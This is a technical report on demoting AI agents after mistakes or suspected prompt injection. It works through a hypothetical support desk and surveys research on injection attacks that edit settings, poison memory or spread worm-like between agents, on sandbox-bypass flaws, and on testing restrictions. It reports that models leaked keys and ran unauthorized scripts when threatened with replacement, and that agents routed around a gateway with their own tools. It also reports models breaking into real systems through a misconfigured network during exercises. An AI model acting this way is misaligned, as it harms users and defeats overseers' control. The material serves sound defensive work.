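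A demoted agent that can still message other agents may tell them what it knows. *Replacement threat drives AI agents to execute unauthorized scripts*, also by Udinmwen (2026), reports that cheap coding models gave away secret keys when other agents offered to help with stalled tasks. A demotion can easily stall a task, so the operator should also cut off messages to other agents. The models also ran untrusted scripts twice as often after being told they would be replaced if they failed. An operator should probably not tell a demoted agent that it will regain its tools if it succeeds.

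The operator can revoke a leaked password, but may not know that it has leaked. *The Convenience Click That Put 2,539 Secrets on Public GitHub* (Smith, 2026) reports that the security firm Apiiro found 2,539 passwords and keys across 1,994 code repositories. They had become public through the "don't ask again" approvals that Claude Code saves to a file. If an approved command contains a password, the password can be saved too. Clearing the agent's prompt does not remove the file or any copies of it.

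### Settings the agent can edit

A demotion can also fail because the agent reverses it. GitHub Copilot's agent mode in the code editor VS Code asked users to confirm terminal commands, but it could edit project files without asking. A setting in one of those files could turn off every confirmation. In the flaw CVE-2025-53773, a prompt injection in a source file made the agent change that setting and then run a command that normally needed the user's approval.

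The reported command only started a calculator, so it leaked nothing, but Dongol's reference agent would never have run it. Withdrawing the agent's permission to run commands wouldn't have fixed the flaw, because the agent could restore that permission by editing the settings file. Dongol proves that two repairs work in a model of the product. The first stops the agent from writing settings after it has read untrusted content. This repair must also turn off automatic approval, in case the agent turned it on earlier. The second keeps the settings permanently out of the agent's reach.

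Microsoft's changes resemble the second repair. Since version 1.104, released in 2025, VS Code approves terminal commands automatically only if the user has turned this on in the chat view, and the agent asks before editing the project's settings files. The support agent's trust level, tool list and saved approvals therefore belong in a system the agent can't write to, even while it is fully trusted.

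### Memory and files that load later

An attacker can also wait for the operator to restore the agent's permissions. In the SpAIware attack on ChatGPT, a document made the assistant save an instruction to its long-term memory. Later conversations loaded the instruction, which made ChatGPT leak the user's messages through image addresses, as Copilot did in EchoLeak.

Dongol models this with a monitor that restores image loading at the start of each session. A new session starts with an empty context, but loading the memory puts the instruction back when the agent can fetch images again. Treating memory as untrusted content fixes this, because loading it then also triggers the fence.

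Ordinary work files can have the same effect. In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, Zha and Wang (2026) studied three open-source agent frameworks, which they don't name because the developers are still fixing them. Agents in these frameworks regularly check a file of pending tasks. A message from the attacker made one agent copy instructions into its file. At the next check, the agent loaded the file and posted the instructions in a shared channel, where other agents copied them into their own files. The instructions reached three agents in a row, including some on different frameworks, with no human involvement after the first message.

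The researchers then repeated the attack on one framework with fewer permissions:

| Permissions removed | Instructions survive in files | Instructions spread to other agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes |
| Messaging | Yes | No |
| File writing | No | Yes |
| Both | No | No |

Removing both permissions prevented the attack but also kept the agent from working normally. These tests removed the permissions before the attack began. If an operator removes file writing after the agent has saved the attacker's instructions, the infected file remains, and the agent will load it at the next check. The models in the study, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, obeyed the instructions every time, but both models are now old, so the result is poor evidence of how often a current model would obey.

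Zha and Wang propose four protections:

- **Core configuration.** The agent can never write to the files that define its identity and policies. Only an administrator can update them.
- **Work files.** If a contaminated model has written a file, the system doesn't load it into the prompt while the agent has high-risk tools. A local program may still check the file and return, for example, an error code.
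- **Memory.** New notes go into a separate store. The system loads a note in later sessions only if it fits a fixed format and meets limits on its source, scope, authority and lifetime.
- **High-risk actions.** After the agent reads outside content, the system blocks these actions or requires approval.

Together, the protections stopped every attack the researchers had demonstrated, though the researchers tested them on only one of the frameworks. The researchers also prove that the protections prevent a contaminated file from leading to a high-risk action, provided that the system mediates every relevant read and action and never loses track of which files are contaminated.

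### Confirming what memory may influence

A fixed format for notes excludes much of what makes memory useful. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent use any saved value once someone has confirmed it. Values from tools and web pages enter memory as untrusted. A separate model can search them, but the agent that acts receives only a reference it can't read. The agent must request confirmation to use a value, and the confirmation gate shows the exact value, its source and the user's original instruction.

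The researchers used Lean to prove two guarantees. First, every value that reaches a sensitive tool was either typed by the user or confirmed by the gate for that tool. Second, untrusted memory can influence the agent's behaviour only through what the gate displays. Both guarantees hold for an agent that changes its plan as it goes, a case that Dongol's theorem doesn't cover.

PerMIT was tested on Trojan Hippo, a benchmark in which a single tool result plants an instruction that stays dormant until a later session. When agents kept recent conversations in their prompts without a defense, the attack success rate ranged from 0% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 80% with Kimi K2.5. No attack succeeded when a language model made the decisions at PerMIT's gate, and even a gate that accepted everything kept the rate at 10% or below. When each model checked its own requests, the average score on harmless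 tasks rose from 81% to 93% for Sonnet but fell from 99% to 83% for GPT-5.4.

The attacks were not tailored to the models at the gate, and the proofs assume that confirmed values deserve trust. A confirmation also doesn't expire and isn't tied to a task. If someone confirms a bank account for the refund tool during one ticket, the agent can use that account with the same tool during another. An operator who discovers an attack therefore has to delete any confirmations made while it was under way.

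### Restoring trust

AWS's graduated scheme promotes an agent after 50 actions with a good enough score. That record may be a reasonable basis for promoting an agent that made mistakes, but it is weak evidence that an injected instruction is gone. A dormant instruction can remain in the agent's prompt or memory through any number of good actions and take effect when the agent regains the tool needed to carry it out.

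For a contaminated session, the operator should restore permissions only after meeting four conditions, and the order matters:

1. **New credentials.** The operator ends the old session, revokes every credential it could have read and issues new ones. If the old session were still running, it might read the replacements.
2. **Cleaned memory.** Someone deletes or checks the notes, task files, settings and saved approvals that the agent could have changed. This has to happen before the next session starts, because that session may load them immediately.
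3. **Fresh context.** The new session starts without the old conversation or a summary of it. A summary written by the contaminated model could repeat the attacker's instructions in other words.
4. **An outside decision.** A person or ordinary code decides that the agent can have its tools back. Zha and Wang do not let the model clear its own contamination, since an injection could make it report that everything is fine.

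Backups make the second condition much easier to meet. If the operator has a copy of the support agent's notes from before the ticket arrived, the operator can restore it without judging each note. A note from an earlier attack would survive the restore, so the operator also has to find out when the first hostile ticket arrived.

The conditions for restoring permissions differ for other kinds of demotion. An agent that refunded the wrong order may do so again in a new session, so the operator first has to find and fix the cause. If the operator restricted the agent only because nobody was on duty overnight, the operator can restore its permissions in the morning. But the support agent will have read strangers' tickets during the night, so it still needs a new session first.

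Giving each ticket its own session, as with narrow permissions, makes most of the cutting and restoring routine. Ordinary code looks up the order before the model sees the ticket, and the monitor revokes the agent's tools as the ticket opens. The agent drafts a plain-text answer for a member of staff, and the session ends. The next session starts with its tools restored and nothing carried over from the previous ticket. This works only if the agent saves no free-text notes, or if loading a note counts as an untrusted read.

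### What would settle the dispute

The fence theorem is the best argument for cutting permissions before exposure. How far it applies to ordinary agents depends on whether it can cover multi-step injections and plans that change during the task.

Dongol partly addresses multi-step injections. Suppose the plan reads an email and sends it back to its author. An injection could overwrite the stored email with a secret, and the planned reply would then leak the secret without any forbidden call. A fence still works if the injected steps run in a sandbox that discards their changes, and if the fence covers their reads as well as their other calls, since which of two pages is read can also reveal a secret.

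Most agents have no such sandbox, so the results of an injected step stay in the prompt and influence the next step. A proof that covered this case would make the theorem much more relevant to these agents, and a counterexample would show which further restriction they need.

Plans that change are a harder problem, because without a fixed plan there is no reference agent to compare with. The agent could revise its plan using only fixed answers from a quarantined reader, and each revision could be treated as a new plan. But the choice of plan can leak information. In one of Dongol's examples, an agent sends the attacker either a 1 or a 0 depending on a quarantined model's answer. Neither number is secret, but an injection can make the answer depend on the user's notes and so reveal one bit of them. PerMIT's proofs show that some guarantees can hold while an agent replans, but they require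 a confirmation for each untrusted value the agent needs to use.

An experiment could show how much the theorem's assumptions matter in practice. Testers would let a current agent that chooses its own steps work normally until its first untrusted read. From then on, they would write the model's output themselves, including its reactions to refused calls. They would compare a fence, a cut several steps later, and a cut followed by restored tools, recording every leaked secret and every action the user hadn't requested. If something got past the fence, they would use the log to identify which assumption had failed. For example, a tool call might have bypassed the monitor, or a file might have carried instructions into the next session.

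## What a reduced mode costs

Operators will only use a strict reduced mode if they can tolerate its drawbacks. Removing a tool makes some tasks impossible, and removing it during a task can leave work unfinished. Staff may switch off a mode that interferes with their work, and an attacker may trigger one on purpose to disable the agent. Most published measurements cover only the tasks the agent can no longer do.

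### Tasks the agent can no longer do

In an early experiment, least privilege appeared to make an agent only slightly less useful. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested a tool filter on GPT-4o, which OpenAI has long since superseded. Before the agent reads anything untrusted, the model picks the tools it needs for the user's task and loses access to the rest. To summarise emails, for example, it keeps the tool for reading email and loses the one for sending it. The filter lowered attack success to 7.5%.

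The choice of tasks helped the filter, because in many of them the user wanted the agent to read something and the attacker wanted it to write something. In 17% of the test cases, the tools needed for the task were also enough for the attack, so the filter offered no protection. The filter also fails when the agent can't tell in advance which tools it will need. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) counts only 6 such tasks among AgentDojo's 97 and presents a benchmark of 60 tasks that all require replanning. For instance, an agent that gave up its email tool at the start can't finish a purchase if the shop emails it a one-time code.

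The table combines the original results with those of two other papers. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) recalculated the original results for 76 AgentDojo tasks, and *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) ran the filter on a newer model.

| Benchmark and model | Harmless tasks completed, without and with the filter | Successful attacks, without and with the filter |
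|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 67.1%, 69.7% | 45.7%, 6.5% |
| AgentDojo, Qwen3-max | 66.3%, 48.3% | 21.2%, 1.5% |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o | 53.3%, 8.3% | 37.8%, 4.2% |
| AgentDyn, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.7%, 1.7% | 20.6%, 0.0% |

The same filter caused no loss of completed tasks in one test and an almost total loss in another. AgentDyn probably overstates the loss for a supervised agent, because the researchers told the agents not to ask the user for confirmation. An agent that could ask for a missing tool might have finished more tasks.

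ToolFence lets an agent gain a permission that its original plan left out if a separate model reviews and approves the request. On AgentDojo with Qwen3-max, ToolFence stopped every attack and the agent still completed 64.3% of harmless tasks. The paper also reports tests with parts of the system removed one at a time, using Llama 3.3 70B on a different benchmark. When the agent could not gain permissions through review, task completion under attack fell from 44.3% to 35.8%, while attack success barely changed. Without the checks on values such as the recipient, attack success rose from 5.1% to 24.0%. A support desk could therefore let its agent request another tool, as long as code still checks who receives the message or the money. The reviewer needs limits too, because it is also a model. On a benchmark of long, multi-step attacks, 29.4% of attacks still succeeded against ToolFence.

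### Which restrictions cost the most

Shavit compared several restrictions on the same tasks by replaying recorded GPT-4o runs. A model first wrote a plan from the user's request, listing the tools needed, any argument values the request determined, and the order of the steps. Ordinary code then checked each recorded call against the plan. It blocked calls to unlisted or out-of-order tools and flagged calls with unexpected arguments for review.

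| What the code enforces | Successful attacks | Harmless tasks with a blocked call | Harmless tasks with a blocked or flagged call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | 9.6% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| Tools and arguments | 4.3% | 16.2% | 32.9% |
| Tools, arguments and order | 2.0% | 31.1% | 40.4% |
| Tools and arguments, local reads exempt | 4.3% | 8.8% | 25.4% |
| All three, local reads exempt | 2.0% | 23.2% | 31.6% |
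| All three, local reads and web pages exempt | 5.8% | 17.5% | 26.8% |

A local read looks up the user's own mail, files or other data without contacting an outsider. Exempting local reads reduced task failures and let no additional attacks through. Exempting web pages as well nearly tripled attack success, because a page's address can carry data out. This supports letting a demoted agent keep local reads while restricting its web tool. However, the figures would not include an attack that leaked data through a supposedly local read.

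The fourth row pairs the 8.8% with an attack figure that counts every flagged call as stopped. An operator gets both numbers only if a reviewer refuses all the malicious calls and approves all the legitimate ones. If nobody is available to review them, the first figure is closer to 25.4%. A replay also can't show whether a blocked agent would have found another way to finish its task, or whether a hijacked one would have found another way to attack.

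### Costs for newer models

In Shavit's live test with GPT-5.2, the model did not follow the injection in any of the 20 runs, so the restrictions had no successful attacks to prevent. In *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026), newer models made seven malicious calls on AgentDojo's banking tasks. An external gateway blocked all seven, but it also blocked one legitimate payment to a new recipient. Restricting payments to a list of known payees will often block legitimate payments, since honest customers also pay people for the first time.

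*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026), the broadest test of recent models, measured only the drawbacks of restricting an agent. It tested 12 combinations of model and harness, including ones with Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 89 command-line tasks. The strictest setting allowed network access only to approved domains, made most files read-only and removed administrator rights. Success rates fell by between 7.1 and 18.3 percentage points, and the cost per task rose by between 16% and 167%. Part of the drop in success came from seven tasks that were impossible under the restrictions.

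On the other 82 tasks, average success fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. The agents ran out of time or submitted wrong solutions, but rarely gave up early. In the two tasks the researchers examined closely, almost all the extra cost came from building workarounds. Nobody had told the agents about the restrictions, so they discovered each one by running into it. An operator can probably avoid some of this waste by telling a demoted agent what it can no longer do.

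The losses were also fairly predictable. The researchers replayed the benchmark's own solutions under the restrictions before looking at the agents' results. On the 50 tasks where the benchmark's solution still worked, the agents' success fell by 2 points. On the 32 that needed a different one, it fell by almost 16 points. A support desk could make a similar forecast by checking which past tickets its staff or agent solved with tools that the reduced mode removes.

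### Work left half finished

Suppose the support agent refunds $40 for order 4471, and the operator demotes the agent before it records the refund. In the next session, the agent finds no record and may refund the customer again.

Marla and Bhatnagar (2026) studied almost exactly this case in *Permission to Retry*. In their example, a payment service issues a refund, the confirmation gets lost, and the agent loses write permission before another process takes over. They simulated 42 sequences of events for each of four recovery rules, and ran them on two workflow systems with the same results.

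| What the next process does | Acceptable outcomes (of 42) | Duplicate refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Sends the refund again under the old approval | 30 | 12 |
| Checks current permission, then sends it again | 36 | 6 |
| Sends it again with the original reference number | 31 | 9 |
| Looks up the first refund and never resends it | 42 | 0 |

A repeated reference number lets some payment services detect a duplicate, but others ignore the number or delete it after a time. Looking up the earlier refund avoided every duplicate, though in 6 of the 42 cases the outcome remained unknown. An empty result doesn't prove that the refund failed, because the service may still be processing it. The simulation used a scripted refund and no language model, so the counts show how each rule can fail, but not how often it would fail in practice.

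The look-up works only if a person or program still has permission to read the payment's status after the demotion. Read-only mode keeps that permission, but revoking all access to the payment service removes it. If the operator suspects that a credential was stolen, ordinary code can do the look-up with a different credential.

The operator has three ways to handle a task that a demotion interrupts:

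- **Stop at once.** This prevents further calls, but it may not stop a refund already on its way. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that revoking an agent's credential doesn't cancel a request it has already submitted. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, give the example of a message waiting in a queue, which another program can still act on after the agent's process has ended. The service that would carry out the request has to block it.
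- **Finish a bounded step.** The operator blocks new refunds but lets the record of the last one go through. Ordinary code can copy the order, amount and receipt from the payment service, so this is safe even if an injection controls the model.
- **Undo the step.** Taking back a refund means charging the customer, which is a new action. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) notes that such an action needs its own permissions and can itself fail. It would also be wrong if the customer deserved the refund.

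For refunds, finishing the record is usually best, and a person should decide whether to try to recover the money. Undoing works better for drafts and internal notes, where the agent's program can restore an earlier version. Stopping at once makes sense if the next step could do harm, but someone must then find out what the previous step did.

Sometimes steps of the task are missing as well as the record. *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (2026) describes a workflow that issued a refund and then skipped the message telling the customer, without reporting the omission. The operator therefore needs a list of the remaining steps, and shouldn't simply ask another agent to carry on. In the recorded runs studied in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (2026), about one in four attempts to continue a partly completed task broke one of the task's requirements.

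A tool that refunds one specified charge can prevent some of these problems. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) treats such a refund as naturally safe to repeat, unlike sending an email. A tool that accepts any amount for any customer lacks this protection.

### Protection that people switch off

The experiments above kept the restrictions on throughout, but a real support desk may turn them off after a few frustrating hours. Suppose, hypothetically, that attacks are equally likely in every session. A mode that blocks 98% of attacks but is on in only half of sessions would prevent about 49% of them, while one that blocks 95% and is on in 90% of sessions would prevent about 86%. In practice, staff are more likely to turn the restrictions off for awkward tickets, which may include the hostile ones.

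Even a small exception can let an agent bypass the gateway. Kodathala tested two agent systems that kept their own shell, file and web tools alongside the gateway. The model used those tools for the sensitive action and never consulted the gateway. An employee who restores a general-purpose tool to finish one ticket could create the same gap.

An operator can make this less likely by offering temporary exceptions that each cover one tool and one ticket. Such exceptions give up less protection than ChatGPT's option to switch off Lockdown Mode for a whole chat. The operator should also count the exceptions, because frequent requests for the same tool suggest that the mode is too strict.

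### Demotions that attackers cause

AWS's graduated scheme demotes an agent as soon as a check finds a known injection phrase in one of the agent's tool calls. The agent could trigger this check by quoting a ticket that contains such a phrase in a note, so anyone who can file a ticket can probably get the agent demoted. This is an inference from the published design, and AWS doesn't report such an attack.

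The tier belongs to the agent, so a demotion in one session restricts its work for every customer. Regaining a tier takes at least 50 actions, or about 13 tickets at four calls each, and another hostile ticket could restart the wait. Under AWS's rule for delegated actions, other agents would also lose permissions when working on the demoted agent's behalf.

AgentDyn provides experimental evidence of a similar problem. One of the defenses it tested, PromptGuard2, discards a tool's entire result, including any information the agent needs, if it detects an injection. With this defense, GPT-4o completed 60% of tasks when there was no attack and 21% when there was. Without a defense, it completed 53% of tasks when there was no attack and 56% when there was. The attacks reduced task completion only when the detector was on, and even then 27% of them achieved the attacker's goal. *From Shield to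 Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that hostile content can also slow down a model that checks an agent's actions, which halts the agent if it has to wait for approval.

If the desk demotes only the session that read the ticket and quarantines that session's notes, the attacker mainly delays their own request, which removes most of the incentive for this attack. This works less well if the hostile text is in something every session reads, such as a shared help page. Someone could also file hundreds of suspicious tickets to overwhelm the staff who check them, so the desk needs to limit tickets per customer.

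The operator should require stronger evidence than a ticket's text before demoting every session, just as it should before a full stop. Giving every session narrow permissions from the start also helps, because there is then little to take away when an injection is detected.

### Measuring both rates together

How much usefulness a reduced mode loses remains disputed, partly because studies often measure usefulness and security on different tasks. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) reports that its system wrongly refused 11.1% of harmless cases and allowed 7.7% of attempts to get around it. Claude Opus 5 alone failed to carry out 3.3% of harmless cases and allowed 89.8% of such attempts. The samples differed, so the paper presents the comparison as only a rough indication. Its first estimate of the usefulness lost with its own system was also too high, because 5 of the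 11 refusals came from a test model that misclassified reads as writes.

A useful experiment would run the same reduced mode on the same tasks and report how many harmless tasks the agent completes and how many attacks succeed. Current models resist most standard injections, so testers can't rely on them to misbehave. *Bounded Agents* (2026) instead inserts the attacker's tool call into the run, as if the model were fully compromised. Testers could count completed tasks with a normal live agent and successful attacks with inserted calls.

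Tests should also lower the permissions partway through some runs. The tool filter and the restrictions in *Permission Denied* apply from the start, so their results can't show how many refunds go unrecorded when an agent loses permissions mid-task. If a reduced mode prevents the agent from completing 9% of tasks, a desk with 200 tickets a day has to pass about 18 of them to staff. The operator can then decide whether the attacks the mode stops are worth that extra work.

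## How to specify and test a reduced mode

An operator has to describe the reduced mode precisely enough for an engineer to build it and a tester to try to break it. "Read-only" is too vague because it doesn't specify whether the support agent may open a courier's page, whether last week's notes still load, or what happens to a refund already in progress.

### What the specification has to cover

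The operator first specifies which event triggers the demotion, who or what detects it, and whether one session or every session loses permissions. For each tool, the operator then lists which data it can reach, what effects it can have, which destinations it can contact, and who can see the result. Labeling tools only as read or write would cover just their effects.

The specification needs separate entries for saved notes, settings files, credentials, helper agents, and links and images in the agent's answers, because they aren't on the tool list.

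The remaining entries cover work in progress, who may restore the agent's permissions, and what the harness does when a check crashes, takes too long or finds no rule for a call.

### Five labels for tools

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes SEAgent, a system that attaches five labels to each tool. Its rules refer to the labels, so a new tool needs labels but usually no new rules. The last two columns of the table show the paper's criteria applied to two of the support agent's tools.

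| Label | What it records | Values | Issue refunds | Open web pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | What the tool acts on | Local, external, physical | External | External |
| Action | What it does | Read, write, execute | Execute | Read |
| Sensitivity | How much harm it can cause | Low, moderate, high | High | Low |
| Privacy | Whether its results contain personal data | General, personal | General | General |
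| Integrity | Whether its results could contain an attacker's text | Trusted, unfiltered | Trusted | Unfiltered |

"Execute" covers actions that others can observe, such as sending a message or making a payment, so a reply to a customer is an execute action.

SEAgent tracks how information moves between tools and checks each new call against its rules. One rule blocks writes and execute actions of moderate or high sensitivity once the agent has received unfiltered content from an external tool. Under this rule, the support agent could not issue a refund after opening a web page, even if nobody had noticed anything suspicious. Another rule blocks the email tool after the agent has read highly sensitive personal data. With correct labels, none of the attacks in two standard collections succeeded. In one of them, AgentDojo, 39% of attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent.

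An operator who copied the published rules would still have some gaps to close:

- Opening a web page counts as a read, so neither rule blocks it, even if the address contains a customer's phone number. The scheme has no label for who can see a call.
- The rule about unfiltered content applies only to external tools. If someone labels the company's own ticket database "local", a hostile ticket doesn't trigger it.
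- SEAgent allows any call that no rule matches, which is the reverse of a fail-safe default.
- When a rule asks the user for a decision, the user can choose to allow the same pattern permanently. That exception then takes priority over the general rule, so a demotion has to delete it.

The labels also depend on judgment. Ji and colleagues had a language model and human reviewers separately label 80 tools. Agreement was 0.95 overall on a scale where 1 is perfect, but only 0.77 for sensitivity. The model rated the sensitivity of a tool for opening web addresses as low, while the reviewers rated it as moderate because the tool could lead a user to a phishing site. In a test of harmless tasks, both false alarms came from a Wikipedia tool labelled "unfiltered". The researchers suggest labelling it "trusted" in real use, although anyone can edit Wikipedia.

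### The support agent's specification

The first table describes the six tools at full trust, including who can see each result.

| Tool | Data it can reach | Effects | Destination, and who can see the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read tickets | Every ticket | May mark a ticket as read | Help-desk system; staff |
| Look up customer records | Every customer's details and orders | None | Records database; nobody outside |
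| Open web pages | Any public page | Sends a request | Any site; the owners of the site and its domain |
| Save notes | Anything in the prompt | Adds text that later sessions load | Memory; staff and later sessions |
| Reply to customers | Anything in the prompt | Sends a message that nobody can recall | Any customer; the recipient |
| Issue refunds | Orders and payment details | Moves money | Payment service; the customer |

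The second table gives one possible specification for two kinds of demotion. After a suspected injection, the harness stops the session that read the hostile text, so the tool entries in the last column describe the new session that takes over the ticket.

| Entry | After mistakes | After a suspected injection |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Two wrong refunds in a week, or one serious error | An employee or a detector flags text in a ticket, page or note |
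| Scope | Every session with the same model, prompt and tools | The session that read the text, and any that loaded its notes |
| Read tickets | The assigned ticket | The assigned ticket, through a quarantined reader with fixed answers |
| Look up customer records | This customer's record | Delivery status of this order |
| Open web pages | The courier's site | None; ordinary code fetches the parcel's status |
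| Save notes | Drafts, which load only after an employee approves them | None |
| Reply to customers | Drafts, which an employee sends | A choice of fixed answers, which an employee sends |
| Issue refunds | Requests for this order, up to the price paid, which an employee approves | None; an employee decides |
| Existing memory | Keep | Restore a copy from before the first hostile ticket |
| Settings and saved approvals | The agent can't edit them; delete approvals for removed tools | The same, and compare the settings with a known good copy |
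| Displayed text | Plain text, without images or active links | The same, in every program that shows it |
| Helper agents | They get the same limits when they act for this agent | No messages to them; check any that the old session contacted |
| Credentials | Replace with narrower ones | Revoke every credential the old session could read or use |
| Work in progress | Record any completed refund, then apply the new limits | Ordinary code checks the status of any refund, using its own credential |
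| Restoring trust | A supervisor, after someone has fixed the cause and rerun the failed cases | Security staff, after checking credentials and memory; always in a new session |
| A check fails or finds no rule | Refuse the call and pass the ticket to staff | Refuse the call and stop the session |

After mistakes, the agent can still write free text, but a person decides what leaves the company. After a suspected injection, it can't write free text, because an attacker could use it to deceive the employee who reads it. The column for mistakes also includes limits on records and web pages, since an agent with poor judgment still reads tickets from strangers.

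The threshold of two refunds a week is only an example, and each company has to choose its own. Every entry should be something a tester can check. For example, a tester can check whether the agent can open sites other than the courier's, but an instruction to be careful with refunds is too vague to test.

### Why the boundary needs its own tests

An engineer might implement "open web pages: none" as an empty list of allowed sites. In 2025, this strictest setting let programs in Claude Code's sandbox connect to any site. The sandbox sends outgoing traffic through a proxy, which should refuse every site that isn't on the list. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025), the underlying library didn't enforce the limit if the list contained no domains. Testing the sandbox with one or two approved sites on the list would not have revealed this fault.

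SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* reports that the sandbox became generally available on 20 October 2025 and that the fix followed on 26 November. The researcher Aonan Guan complained that the security notice named only the library, which most Claude Code users have never heard of, so a company that had relied on the setting had no way to know about the fault. Guan also found a second fault, in which the filter and the operating system placed the end of a host name at different points. A specially formed name could pass the filter as an approved site but connect to an attacker's server. Anthropic had already found this fault and released the fix on 31 March 2026, three days before Guan's report.

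The people who set up an environment can also be wrong about what it allows. Anthropic's September 2026 account describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during hacking exercises. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. A support agent is unlikely to do anything similar, because these models had been told to attack a target and ran without their usual cyber safeguards. But any operator could make the same mistake about a network connection.

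Neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the exercises had noticed the open connection. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) concludes that checking every route to the internet beforehand would have helped reveal it. Searching the logs afterwards was slow, and the first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a set of runs that also had internet access. One of those runs, from January 2026, turned out to be the fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further case as serious.

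Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on one layer of protection, the environment's configuration. The company now asks partners who test models without cyber safeguards to verify the isolation before every evaluation and to have the model try to escape under close supervision. It also wants prompts to state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims that the model has no access. The same applies to a demoted agent. If the harness tells the support agent that it can't send messages, but a fault leaves the reply tool working, the agent may conclude that its replies don't reach anyone.

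### Call each forbidden action directly

A tester should first leave the model out, because a model that declines to make a forbidden call reveals nothing about whether the boundary would have stopped it. A script makes the calls instead, from the same process and with the same credentials as the demoted agent:

1. List every forbidden action, including other routes to the same effect, such as a helper agent, a saved approval or the agent's credential on another machine.
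2. Try each one. Then check the payment service, the database and a test server outside the company for any effect, since an error message doesn't prove that nothing happened.
3. Try each allowed action too. If those also fail, the refusals may only mean that the system is down.
4. Repeat with unusual settings and values, such as an empty list, a missing field or a malformed host name.
5. Switch off the service that makes the decisions and confirm that the harness refuses every call.

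Trying to reach the test server with an empty list would have exposed CVE-2025-66479 immediately. Finding the second sandbox fault would have required testing with malformed host names.

The check on allowed actions prevents an error that has occurred in published research. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (Bounite and Iklassov, 2026) found that a standard benchmark reported an attack success rate of 0% for runs in which the model's server had rejected every request. It recommends a third verdict, "inconclusive", for runs that measured nothing.

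*The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026), which tests what agents disclose in their tool calls, separately reports failures to extract a call's contents. Its software succeeded on 109 of 120 responses, but on only 14 of 24 from Claude Haiku 4.5. The experiment captures each call before it runs, so it measures what a model tries to send. Testing the boundary requires measuring what data arrives outside it.

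### Change a planted secret

To look for leaks, the tester keeps the attacker's text fixed and changes only a secret:

1. Set up two identical copies of the support desk that differ in one planted value, such as a customer's phone number.
2. Give both copies the same hostile ticket.
3. Record everything an outsider could observe, including replies, web requests, name lookups and images, with their order and timing.
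4. Compare the two records.

This finds leaks that a search for the phone number would miss, such as the agent choosing between two courier pages based on the number's last digit.

The records can also differ by chance, because a language model may answer the same prompt differently each time. Bounite and Iklassov run the same configuration twice to measure this variation, and count only differences that exceed it. The tester can avoid the variation by replacing the model with a script that always tries to reveal the secret. This also covers the worst case, in which an injection controls everything the model writes.

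Some information is supposed to get out, such as the delivery date a customer asked for. *AgentSecBench* (2026) allows for this by defining security as the absence of any influence beyond permitted leakage. The tester keeps the delivery date the same in both copies and plants the secret in a field that the reduced mode should never reveal. A choice among fixed replies still reveals a few bits, so the specification should state how many are allowed, and the tester then checks that no more get through.

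### Change the attacker's text

To look for hijacks, the tester changes only the ticket and keeps the trusted inputs fixed. For the support agent, the trusted inputs are the customer's account, the order, the courier's record and any decisions by staff. One version of the ticket is an honest question about the late parcel, and the others add hostile instructions. The tester then compares, across the ticket versions, every refund, reply, note, settings change and message the agent sends to another agent.

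The agent should answer different questions differently, so not every difference is a fault. For each difference, the tester asks whether an honest ticket could have had the same effect. A customer can have a refund request passed to staff by asking, but no honest ticket should produce two refunds for one order. The order of events also matters. In an example from Dongol, whose formal definitions underlie both kinds of comparison, an attacker delays a payment until after the user has cancelled it, so the run contains the same inputs and payment as a normal one but in a different order.

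Neither comparison can replace the other. In Dongol's model, EchoLeak counts as a leak but not a hijack, because Copilot displayed such images anyway. The attack on GitHub Copilot's settings counts only as a hijack.

The test tickets should be as vague as real ones. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) groups tasks by how much the user leaves to outside content. It tests PIGuard, a filter that looks for injected instructions, on the older model GPT-4o-mini. Attacks succeeded in 17% of cases when the user had specified the whole task, and in 54% when outside text determined what the agent should do. Most of the support agent's work is of the second kind, because the ticket determines the task.

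### Demote the agent in mid-task

A reduced mode that works from the start of a session may fail when the agent is switched into it partway through. The tester repeats an ordinary refund, demoting the agent at a different point in each run: before each tool call, during each call, and after the last one. A task with four calls has nine such points.

After each demotion, the tester checks that:

- the harness refuses the next forbidden call, including one that the model requested just before the demotion;
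- no queued message or scheduled job carries on with the old permissions;
- the customer has received at most one refund, and the records match the payment service;
- helper agents have lost the same permissions;
- reopening the old session does not bring any permissions back.

The tester then restores the agent's permissions and checks that the new session contains nothing from the old one. An easy way to check is to plant a harmless marker in a note before the demotion and confirm that it does not appear in the new session's prompt.

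### Repeat after every tool change

A test result applies only to the system tested. A new tool, a wider credential or a sandbox update can open a route that was closed. So can a change outside the agent, such as help-desk software starting to show link previews. The direct calls and scripted comparisons don't need a language model, so a company can run them automatically before each release. AWS's graduated scheme, which reinstalls the last version of an agent that passed its tests, depends on such a suite.

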